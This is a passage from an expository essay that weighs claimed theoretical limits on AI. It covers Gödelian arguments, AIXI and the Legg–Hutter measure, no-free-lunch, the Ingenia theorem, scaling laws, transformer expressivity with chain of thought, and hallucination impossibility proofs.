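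Turing had answered the objection eleven years before Lucas's paper. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" he accepted that any particular machine has questions it cannot answer correctly, but pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that outdoing one machine does not mean outdoing them all, because another machine might answer the question that the first got wrong.

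The logician Solomon Feferman, who reviewed *Shadows of the Mind* in 1996, objected that mathematicians don't search mechanically through proofs but use trial and error, insight and inspiration. This is a fair description, but it doesn't separate mathematicians from machines, since programs can also make guesses and discard the bad ones. Feferman also thought that everyday mathematics fits within formal systems. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them formalised in Lean, and any proof that Lean can check fits within a formal system. It is hard to find a case where a machine failed to do something useful because it couldn't prove its own Gödel sentence.

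### Penrose's appeal to new physics

Penrose thinks the mind has a natural explanation, so he holds that if human understanding goes beyond computation, the brain must use a physical process that no computer can simulate. This position is difficult to defend because all known physical laws are computable, as *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, a 1990s critique of Penrose, points out. He therefore looked for a gap in known physics.

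Penrose chose the collapse of the wave function as the gap. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of several states at once, called a superposition, but a measurement finds only one of them. Standard theory treats the result as random. Penrose proposed that gravity causes the collapse after a time of roughly τ = ħ/E, where E measures how much the gravitational fields of the alternative states differ. A superposition of a single atom would last about ten million years, and one of a kilogram object about 10⁻³⁷ seconds. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that these collapses occur in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside brain cells, and that their results are neither random nor computable.

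The evidence for this is weak. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that superpositions in microtubules would break down within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while brain cells take milliseconds to fire. Hameroff and others dispute his assumptions. In 2020 physicists working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy reported finding none of the faint radiation that a simple model of gravitational collapse predicts. Penrose's own version does not necessarily produce that radiation, so the result does not rule it out.

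Better evidence of quantum effects in the brain would not be enough to support Penrose's argument, because an ordinary computer can simulate standard quantum mechanics to any desired accuracy, although it may take an extremely long time. For his argument to work, the outcome of a quantum collapse must be non-computable, and evolution must have linked those outcomes to correct judgements about mathematics. Nobody has observed a non-computable process of this kind, in brains or elsewhere.

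### Halting problems that people cannot solve

The halting problem may seem to limit computers more directly than Gödel's theorem does. No program can solve it in every case, and incompleteness follows from this. If a formal system proved only truths and could settle whether any given program halts, a computer could go through the system's proofs in order until it found the answer. That would solve the halting problem in every case, which no program can do.

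People don't have a perfect way to tell whether a program will stop either. Consider a program of a few lines that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Whether it stops depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and is still unproven. A person or a machine may settle a particular case by finding a clever proof. To do better than machines in principle, people would need a method that gets every case right. If they could write the method down as exact instructions, Turing's proof would apply to it. If they couldn't, they would need an insight that never fails on any program, and nothing in the history of mathematics suggests that anybody has one.

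### A maximum that no program can reach

Uncomputability also appears in the theory of the most intelligent possible machine. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers every computable environment in which the total reward always stays between 0 and 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 more bits to describe counts about a millionth as much. Deep Blue gets a very low score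 because it can only play chess. A simple program that tracks which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it could exploit some regularity in many environments.

AIXI, the agent with the highest score, treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation, it updates those probabilities. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action, weighting the remaining hypotheses by their probability, takes the best next step, and repeats the process. AIXI can still do badly in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a player wins $10 for each "yes" but is shot on the thirteenth. After twelve wins, saying "yes" again is the intelligent choice on the evidence, although a less intelligent player who said "no" would survive.

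No computer can run AIXI, partly because K is uncomputable. To find the shortest program that produces something, we would need to know which shorter programs will eventually produce it and which will run forever, and that would require solving the halting problem. Therefore, no program can achieve the maximum score.

But programs can get as close to AIXI's score as we like. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. A program could store what AIXI would do for the first k steps and then do anything after that. If each reward counts for 95% as much as the one before, a program that stores 100 steps comes within 0.006 of AIXI's score on the scale from 0 to 1.

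The same example shows why the theory doesn't explain how to build such an agent. Even if the environment could send only two different signals at each step, the table would need more than 10³⁰ entries, and there is no general procedure for working them out. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, describe other algorithms that approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computation, though the brute-force ones need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. They also suggest that training a language model to predict huge amounts of text is a limited approximation of the universal prediction at AIXI's core, and that an agent would need planning and search as well. They think this gives some support to the idea that current methods could achieve a great deal, but say that the arguments are "neither complete nor conclusive".

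If brains are computable, people cannot reach the maximum either, and there is no reason to think they are close to it. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would even outscore some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses.

### Problems with the measure

An agent's score depends on which programming language, or more exactly which universal Turing machine, we use to measure complexity. The choice matters little for complexity itself. Switching machines changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, because either machine can simulate the other. But that difference can change the weights of environments enormously, and AIXI may never gather enough evidence to correct bad initial weights.

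Leike and Hutter construct a starting point that makes AIXI nearly certain that departing from some arbitrary policy leads to "hell", meaning zero reward forever. AIXI then follows that policy as long as the rewards are reasonably high, and never learns that this belief is false. Even with its starting point unchanged, AIXI scores close to zero if the test gives nearly all the weight to an environment that punishes whatever AIXI does first. If a different universal Turing machine sets the test's weights, an agent that does nothing is almost optimal. Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

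Genewein and colleagues acknowledge another criticism, that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what we care about. A system with a lower average might be more useful in the one world we live in. Restricting the measure to relevant environments would require assumptions about which ones are relevant. AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. A 2025 extension of the theory addresses this limitation.

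So I would not treat the Legg–Hutter score as an objective scale with people at one point and superintelligence at another.

But whichever reference machine we choose, no program reaches the top score, and some programs come arbitrarily close to it.

### Powerful predictors and the limits of proof

Since nobody can build AIXI, a simple and computable substitute would be very useful. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves that there isn't one, at least for predicting sequences of 0s and 1s. As in the halting proof, we can take any predictor and construct a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the one it predicts. The program that generates this sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, so every simple predictor gets every digit of some simple sequence wrong. A predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore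 have a complexity of at least about n itself. Such predictors exist, and they need to be only slightly more complex than that.

Legg also proves that, beyond some level of complexity, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular predictor is this powerful. Suppose a system could do so at complexity n = 1,000,000. A short program could then search the system's proofs, stop at the first one of this kind, and output that predictor. Apart from a fixed amount of code, the program needs only about 30 bits to specify n. But it would output a predictor that takes about a million bits to describe, which is a contradiction once n is large enough. Legg estimates that the limit sets in at an n of only around 1,000.

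These theorems restrict what we can prove about powerful predictors, but they don't make the predictors less powerful. The need for complexity is not much of an obstacle to neural networks with billions of parameters. Legg expected that work on very general predictors would have to become mainly experimental, and companies now develop language models mainly by experiment. The lack of proofs matters more for safety, and for designs such as the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement.

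The sequences that are hard to predict are also very unusual. Legg shows that one fixed, simple predictor can eventually learn any sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, although it would need an impractical amount of time. Sequences that require complex predictors are practically impossible to generate, so they are unlikely to come up in anyone's work. If a person's predictions are computable, there is also a sequence that contradicts every one of them.

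### Recent papers on incompleteness and AI

To argue from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that machines are more limited than people, someone would have to identify a task that no formal system can do and show that people can do it. Recent papers that invoke Gödel don't do this.

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines Gödel's theorem with chaos, in which small measurement errors grow exponentially. He argues that an agent in an arbitrary chaotic environment cannot compute how far ahead its own predictions will stay accurate. He does not claim a new incompleteness result, and his argument is a proof sketch that relies on the halting problem and Gödel's second theorem.

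Even if the sketch can be made rigorous, it would show only that an agent has no single method for calculating the prediction horizon of every possible system, and people lack such a method too. For a particular system, the paper gives a formula based on how fast errors grow, how precise the measurements are and how much error is tolerable. A weather service can also estimate its horizon by comparing old forecasts with what happened. Ganguly also suggests that long chains of reasoning inevitably degrade, but this doesn't follow from being unable to calculate a horizon in every case. He describes his remarks about language models as "illustrative rather than empirical".

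Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argues that AGI cannot emerge from current neural networks at any scale. The abstract lists the Gödelian argument among the ideas the paper draws on, but one appendix argues against it. Bui's main objection is that neural networks are static function approximators that lack the structure intelligence requires. This objection concerns one kind of architecture, whereas Gödel's theorem applies equally to every consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, so it gives no reason to single out neural networks.

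## Is general ability too hard to learn from data?

Even if a machine with human abilities is logically possible, engineers still have to build one. Developers of language models rely on training to find suitable parameters, and training might not find them in a reasonable time. Critics have used the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that no learner can be general, and a 2024 proof to argue that learning to behave like a person would take an astronomical amount of computation.

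### No free lunch

Suppose a box has three on-off switches and a lamp. The switches have 2³ = 8 settings, and a rule determines whether the lamp is on for each one, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learner sees what the lamp does for six settings and has to predict the other two. Four rules fit what it has seen, one for each possible outcome of the last two settings. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both settings right under one of these rules, one right under two of them, and neither right under the fourth. Averaged over the four rules, every learner is therefore right half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this result, showing that no method does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen when averaged over all possible problems.

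But giving all 256 rules equal weight is the same as assuming that a separate coin toss decided whether the lamp is on in each setting, so seeing some settings doesn't help predict the others. A learner might instead assume that the lamp depends only on how many switches are on. This is true of 16 rules, and under any of them four well-chosen examples are enough for the learner to get the other four settings right. Under the remaining 240 rules it is right about 47% of the time on average instead of 50%, a small loss compared with the gain when its assumption holds.

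François Chollet, who wrote the machine-learning library Keras and later devised the ARC tests, used the theorem in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because no algorithm can beat chance across all possible problems. In his view, intelligence only makes sense relative to a specific problem, and human intelligence is specialised for the problem of being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus.

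Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that works on risks from advanced AI, answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He quotes Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and thought that using it to set limits on AI was "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky then compares several ways of predicting the flips of a coin that may be biased:

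- One predictor always gives heads a 73% chance, so it does well only if the coin has that bias.
- Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails that is about 67%, and the rule can adapt to any other bias as well.
- A person can also notice that the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule would just settle on a one-third chance of heads.
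- Solomonoff induction, the uncomputable method of prediction at AIXI's core, would eventually find any pattern that a short program can generate.

Each predictor works in more kinds of world than the one before, and the ones that learn do little worse than guessing if the coin is fair. By contrast, someone who believed that every sequence was equally likely would see a thousand heads in a row and still give the next flip a 50% chance of tails. Yudkowsky points out that people can work on the Moon, although they didn't evolve for it, because it has enough in common with the Earth. They would fail in a universe without regularities, but an AI doesn't need to work in such a universe.

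This is a good answer to the theorem, though Chollet is still right that general ability is relative to some range of problems, as in Majumdar's definition. Majumdar adds that human competence reflects adaptation to a narrow range of tasks, so people don't meet any formal standard of generality either. Machines could still outperform people across the range of problems people care about.

### The Ingenia theorem

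The 2024 proof by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, is a more serious challenge. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a program with human abilities could exist, but they deny that anyone could find one by learning from examples.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The data are perfect, and each example pairs a situation with something that a person might do in it. Situations are strings of n bits, and behaviours are also strings of bits. For each situation s, some set Bₛ of the possible behaviours B is human-like. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

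Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is how often a random choice of behaviour would be human-like, and ε(n) is the small margin by which the program must beat that. The margin may shrink as the situation length n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Suppose 1% of behaviours are human-like, situations are 100 bits long and the margin is 1/n². The program then has to be human-like 1.01% of the time. Ingenia only has to succeed with some small probability, which may also shrink no faster than a fixed power of 1/n.

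To show that this is still too hard, van Rooij and colleagues use a reduction, which means proving that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another problem thought to have none. The other problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. Given samples of n-bit inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, the task is to decide whether a short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, under the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms.

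Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could treat the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours, run the method many times and test each resulting program on fresh samples. If the best program clearly beat chance, we would answer that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does. We would almost always be right, so we would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. That is supposed to be impossible, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia has no such method, a result they call the Ingenia theorem.

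They conclude from the theorem that, as situations approach real-world complexity, learning to be human-like would take astronomical amounts of time and data. They say existing systems must therefore be "decoys" that impress people in casual use but go wrong in exponentially many situations. They also argue that building one ability at a time wouldn't help, because a fast way to build the parts and join them would be a fast way to build the whole. The theorem gives Ingenia a fixed distribution of situations, so it doesn't rely on Landgrebe and Smith's claim that non-ergodic environments can't be modelled.

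### Whose behaviour is in the data?

The proof has a gap, which the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identified within weeks. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) explains that the informal version of the problem draws its examples from human behaviour. In the proof, the examples can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, and Ingenia's method has to work on all of them, which is far harder. A method might learn human behaviour very well and still be useless on the artificial samples in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the reduction fails.

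Human behaviour is far more regular than an arbitrary distribution. Chess players make legal moves, and people mostly write letters that form words. The output of a cryptographic hash function, by contrast, really is unlearnable, because the function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the result looks random. So the proof shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists already knew.

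The same reasoning would also rule out things that machines have already learned. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so we could replace human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and "prove" that learning to classify those photographs is intractable. Neural networks have classified them well since 2012. Because ImageNet has a fixed size and intractability is about how difficulty grows, a defender could reject this example. Guerzhoy has another, learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than mid-grey on average, which is easy for images of any size. By the same argument, that would be intractable too.

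Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and a reason to think that it includes unlearnable patterns. One possible reason is that people can follow any algorithm, including those with random-looking results. But people have small working memories, so they do long calculations on paper. If the data include the written steps, the pattern may become easy to learn. Without those steps, the task may become unreasonable, like predicting an encrypted message without the key.

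A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a bias that suits photographs, much as the assumption about counting switches suits 16 of the 256 rules. Nobody has proved that no suitable bias exists for general intelligence. Children learn to behave much like the people around them from a few years of examples, although evolution has shaped their brains for the purpose.

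van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper, restate the theorem and say that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. They don't answer Guerzhoy's objection. He, for his part, doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But until somebody closes the gap, the Ingenia theorem is not a barrier to AGI.

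### Hard problems with easy cases

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular satisfiability problem intractable because satisfiability in general is NP-complete. If each condition involves at most two switches, rather than the three allowed in 3-SAT, a fast algorithm can always solve the problem.

Engineers also solve enormous satisfiability problems that have no such restriction. For example, a chip designer may need to know whether any input could make two versions of a circuit give different results. This problem can have a million switches, and the number of possible settings then has over 300,000 digits. Instead of trying them all, a modern solver fixes one switch, follows the consequences, and fixes another. When it reaches a contradiction, it works out which choices caused it and adds a condition that rules out that combination. This works well on circuits because people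 design them in an orderly way. The same solver can fail on a random problem with about a thousand switches if the number of conditions makes it especially hard.

A similar result applies to training neural networks. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with just two hidden units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) presents this as a barrier but acknowledges that it is a worst-case result. Developers routinely train networks with billions of parameters, partly because they don't need a perfect fit and partly because nobody chose the examples to be difficult. Researchers can't tell from theory how often training will find good parameters on a realistic budget, so they have to measure what it achieves.

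### What more parameters and data buy

Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to such measurements. The best known comes from 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over all the tokens. A model with a loss of L is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among e^L equally likely tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

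DeepMind used this work to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The formula gives these results for Chinchilla and for larger versions of it:

| Model | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 6.9 |
| 10 times the parameters | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.89 | 6.6 |
| 10 times the data | 0.083 | 0.086 | 1.86 | 6.4 |
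| 10 times both | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 | 6.1 |
| Unlimited parameters and data | 0 | 0 | 1.69 | 5.4 |

A tenfold rise in N removes 54% of the parameter term, and a tenfold rise in D removes 48% of the data term. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so increasing both tenfold takes about a hundred times as much computation but only halves the distance to E. Returns diminish steeply even if developers can find ten times as much text.

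The exact numbers are less reliable than the shape of the curve. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, reconstructed the data from a chart in the DeepMind paper and found that the published formula fitted the data poorly. They estimated E at about 1.82, α at 0.35 and β at 0.37, which means that a tenfold rise in data removes 57% of the data term. Their value for E roughly equals the loss the original formula predicts for ten times the parameters and data. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws have predicted improvements well over limited ranges, but that simple ones sometimes fail.

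E mostly reflects how unpredictable text is, rather than a ceiling on ability, even though no amount of parameters or data takes the loss below it. Nobody can predict a fair die with an average loss below ln 6, or about 1.79, and no amount of intelligence reveals what a stranger will write after "For lunch I had". The fitted value might also include errors that this type of network would make at any size and with any amount of data, and the fit can't separate those errors from the unpredictability of the text.

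A model whose loss fell to E, the unpredictability of the text itself, would be very capable. It would have to work out the next token whenever that token followed from the earlier ones, as the answer to a long sum does. E also applies only to predicting text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards correct answers.

Chinchilla's loss is also hard to reconcile with the Ingenia theorem. Writing is a kind of human behaviour, and a model picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. If it is only as uncertain as someone choosing among seven, it does far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could rightly reply that text is a narrow sample of what people do. But they said that no practical system could beat chance by even a small margin, and language models beat it by far more than that on this sample.

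### From loss to capability

A small change in loss can accompany a large change in ability. Suppose that one token in every thousand is the result of a difficult calculation, and that the probability a model gives to the right result rises from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.0045, a tenth of what Chinchilla would gain from ten times as many parameters. Loss can also fall with little change in useful ability, if the model gets better at guessing things that don't matter to anybody.

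Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for more efficient algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year. They multiply annual gains of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from rising investment and 3-fold from better algorithms, which makes 11.25, and round down. While this growth lasts, capability will rise linearly if each equal gain requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, and exponentially if capability is proportional to effective compute. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, or anything in between.

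The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough measure of AI progress so far. Models rarely all take the same tests, and old tests become too easy, so Epoch AI uses a statistical model that estimates each system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. This puts systems that never took the same test on one scale. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The score rose by about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

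The index shows no sign of levelling off by September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning from data had already reached its limit. But it has the weaknesses of its component benchmarks, and its units are partly conventional, so a steady rise in points may not mean a steady rise in usefulness. The rise is also compatible with diminishing returns. If effective compute really grew tenfold a year, each tenfold increase has recently added about 15 points, and the next 15 would require another tenfold increase. Developers have sustained the steady rise by increasing their inputs exponentially, so a shortage of money, chips or data could slow it even if no theoretical barrier exists.

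## Do today's language models have provable limits?

A trained transformer performs only a fixed number of sequential steps for each token it writes, however much computation was used to train it. It turns each input token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 96 layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones, and a small network then transforms the result. Each layer processes all the positions at once, so a longer input requires more parallel computation but no more layers.

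This makes transformers quick to train, because a chip can process a whole passage in parallel. But if each step of a calculation depends on the result of the previous step, a long enough calculation may not fit into the available layers.

### What one pass can compute

Computer scientists study this limit by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A problem is in the class TC⁰ if circuits can solve it with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, and a longest path that doesn't grow with the input. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that a transformer answering immediately can only solve problems in TC⁰.

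*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that the proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit and joins the circuits together. The transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the longest path through the combined circuit is also fixed. Attention needs the majority gates because it averages over the whole input. The proof also assumes that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only logarithmically with input length, which comes to about 20 bits for a million tokens.

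The following cup game probably lies outside TC⁰. Somebody hides a ball under one of five cups, swaps pairs of cups n times, and asks where the ball is. With only two cups, a TC⁰ circuit can find the ball by checking whether the number of swaps is odd. Mathematicians know cleverer shortcuts for three and four cups, but nobody has found one for five. Merrill and Sabharwal give the general version of this task, simulating any machine with a finite number of states. They also give the example of deciding whether there is a route from one point to another in a network of one-way streets.

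I say "probably" because nobody has proved that these tasks are outside TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is still unknown whether TC⁰ equals P. Hardly anyone expects them to be equal, but this limit on transformers rests partly on a conjecture.

The limit also concerns inputs that grow without end, and it may be quite high for inputs of a realistic size. A model could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, covering a million swaps in 20 rounds instead of using a separate layer for each swap. A model may not learn such an efficient method in training, though. Merrill and Sabharwal cite tests in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed at problems of this type, and in which GPT-4 did worse as the chain of dependent steps grew longer.

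### What chain of thought adds

A person playing the cup game keeps track of the ball after every swap rather than working out the answer all at once at the end. A model can do the same by writing down the ball's position after each swap, because the next position depends only on the last one and the next swap. Each new token goes back into the model as input, so the number of steps it can do in sequence grows with the amount of text it writes.

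How much this helps depends on how much the model is allowed to write. The table combines Merrill and Sabharwal's results with later ones from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, where n is the length of the input.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Who won a vote |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ | No known gain |
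| About n | Every task for a machine with finitely many states | The ball under five cups |
| About n² | Some harder problems as well | Routes through one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Solving linear equations |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute | Any algorithm |

Merrill and Sabharwal prove the result about P by having the transformer simulate a Turing machine. Each token records one step, including the symbol the machine writes and the direction it moves along the tape. The transformer has no tape, so it has to compute which symbol would be at the machine's current position. It adds up all the moves to find the position, finds the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol written then.

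Attention makes this awkward because it calculates averages, not sums. If the machine is at position 3 after 10 steps, the model gets 3/10, and if it is there again after 30 steps, the model gets 3/30. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by pairing each average with 1 divided by the number of steps. The pairs (3/10, 1/10) and (3/30, 1/30) point in the same direction, so the model can scale them to the same length, which makes them identical, and recognise that the position is the same.

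Their construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual way of scaling the vectors. Kolaitis and Sengupta include a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention can also simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much they can write.

Like the universal approximation theorem, these results don't guarantee that training will find the right parameters. A fixed power of n can also be very large. For an input of 10,000 tokens, n² is 100 million. Merrill and Sabharwal think running a large model a polynomial number of times is probably impractical in general.

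### Memory and tools

A real model also has a limited context window, which is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as a typical size, and some models can handle a million or more. When a chain of thought outgrows the window, the model can no longer use the beginning, including any notes it wrote there.

External memory removes this restriction. In 2023 the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans showed that an existing language model could simulate a universal Turing machine, without retraining, if ordinary software stored its outputs and fed the relevant ones back to it. Like any other computer, the combined system can keep running as long as somebody supplies more storage.

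Tools make the limits on a single pass even less important. An agent that has to multiply two enormous matrices can write and run a few lines of code, which may loop billions of times while the model does nothing. The model only needs to write the right program and interpret its output.

### The argument from the cost of one pass

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, nevertheless argue that agents must fail at tasks beyond a certain complexity. They start from the amount of computation attention requires. If the prompt has N tokens and each vector has d numbers, one pass takes roughly N²·d operations, whatever the prompt asks for. A small Llama model performed exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on every 17-token prompt they gave it. They conclude that if a prompt contains a task that needs n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N, a language model or an agent built on one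 will "unavoidably hallucinate".

The argument relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It implies that some yes-or-no problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in about n². So a model that has to answer such a problem in a single pass must get some instances wrong, and this part of the argument is sound.

Their examples are less convincing. One is the multiplication of two n by n matrices, which takes about n³ steps by the usual method. But the prompt must include both matrices, which together contain 2n² numbers. If n is 100, N is at least 20,000 and N² is at least 400 million, while the multiplication takes only a million steps. By Sikka and Sikka's measure, one pass has more than enough operations. Since n is smaller than N, n³ can exceed N²·d only if the prompt has more than d tokens, and d is in the thousands for current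 models.

The bigger problem is that an agent isn't limited to one pass. Another of their examples is a request to list every string of k symbols from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ᵏ such strings, so a model that lists them all has to write at least 2ᵏ tokens. It does a full pass for each token, so its total computation grows with the length of the answer.

Sikka and Sikka briefly argue, for two reasons, that the limit also applies to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought. The first is that each pass still has the same complexity. That is true but doesn't matter, since Merrill and Sabharwal proved that many limited passes can together solve anything in P. The second is that models may write far fewer tokens than complex tasks require. This is a reasonable point about today's products, but cost is what limits the number of tokens, so this is a practical bottleneck.

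They also claim that agents cannot check each other's work, because checking is often harder than doing the task. For instance, an agent would have to compare about 10¹⁷ routes to confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. But they assume that the agent may not use shortcuts. A standard method from 1962, which builds up the best route from the best partial routes, needs a few hundred million steps, and an agent could write that program and run it in seconds. For many other tasks, checking is much easier than solving.

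The limits that survive are fairly modest. A model that must answer at once will get some long problems wrong, and problems that take exponential time remain out of reach for large inputs, as they do for every computer and person. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and mention efforts to combine models with more rigorous software. This concession applies to most of the agents that companies now sell.

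### *The Illusion of Thinking*

As evidence that reasoning models fail beyond a certain level of difficulty, Sikka and Sikka cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Apple researchers released in June 2025. The researchers tested models on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always succeeded with five disks, which take 31 moves, and almost never with ten, which take 1,023. In a river-crossing puzzle, the model failed even with only three pairs of travellers, although the solution takes just 11 moves. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed at about the same number of disks even when the prompt included the algorithm for solving it.

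Critics replied within days. Alex Lawsen pointed out that the models had to write out every move, so the largest puzzles needed more text than their output limits allowed. He also noted that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, and that the Apple researchers had counted these cases as failures. When he asked for a program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

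The objection about unsolvable puzzles is clearly right, but the one about length explains only some of the failures. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens. If each move takes about ten tokens, a Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks would not fit, but one for ten disks would need only about 10,000. Researchers in Spain who repeated the tests that July came to a similar view. Once they removed the impossible cases, models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs, but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks.

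These experiments tested only a few models from early 2025, so they cannot establish a theoretical barrier. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem implies that a transformer with the right parameters could write out every move correctly. The experiments do show that a model can have the right algorithm available and still fail to follow it when writing out each step for hundreds of steps. Most people would probably make mistakes too. Whether such mistakes must ruin long tasks depends on how errors accumulate and whether the system can catch them.

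### Theorems about false statements

Other theorems concern hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that a model presents as fact. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the boldest claim, that hallucination provably cannot be eliminated from language models.

Their proof uses the same trick as the halting proof and Legg's proof about predictors, but applies it to a whole list of models at once. It numbers the models in some class 0, 1, 2 and so on, and numbers all possible questions the same way. It then defines the "correct" answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number, so every model gets at least one question wrong. The result is stronger if the correct answer must also differ from the answers of all earlier models in the list. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every question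 after it, and every other model is also wrong about infinitely many questions.

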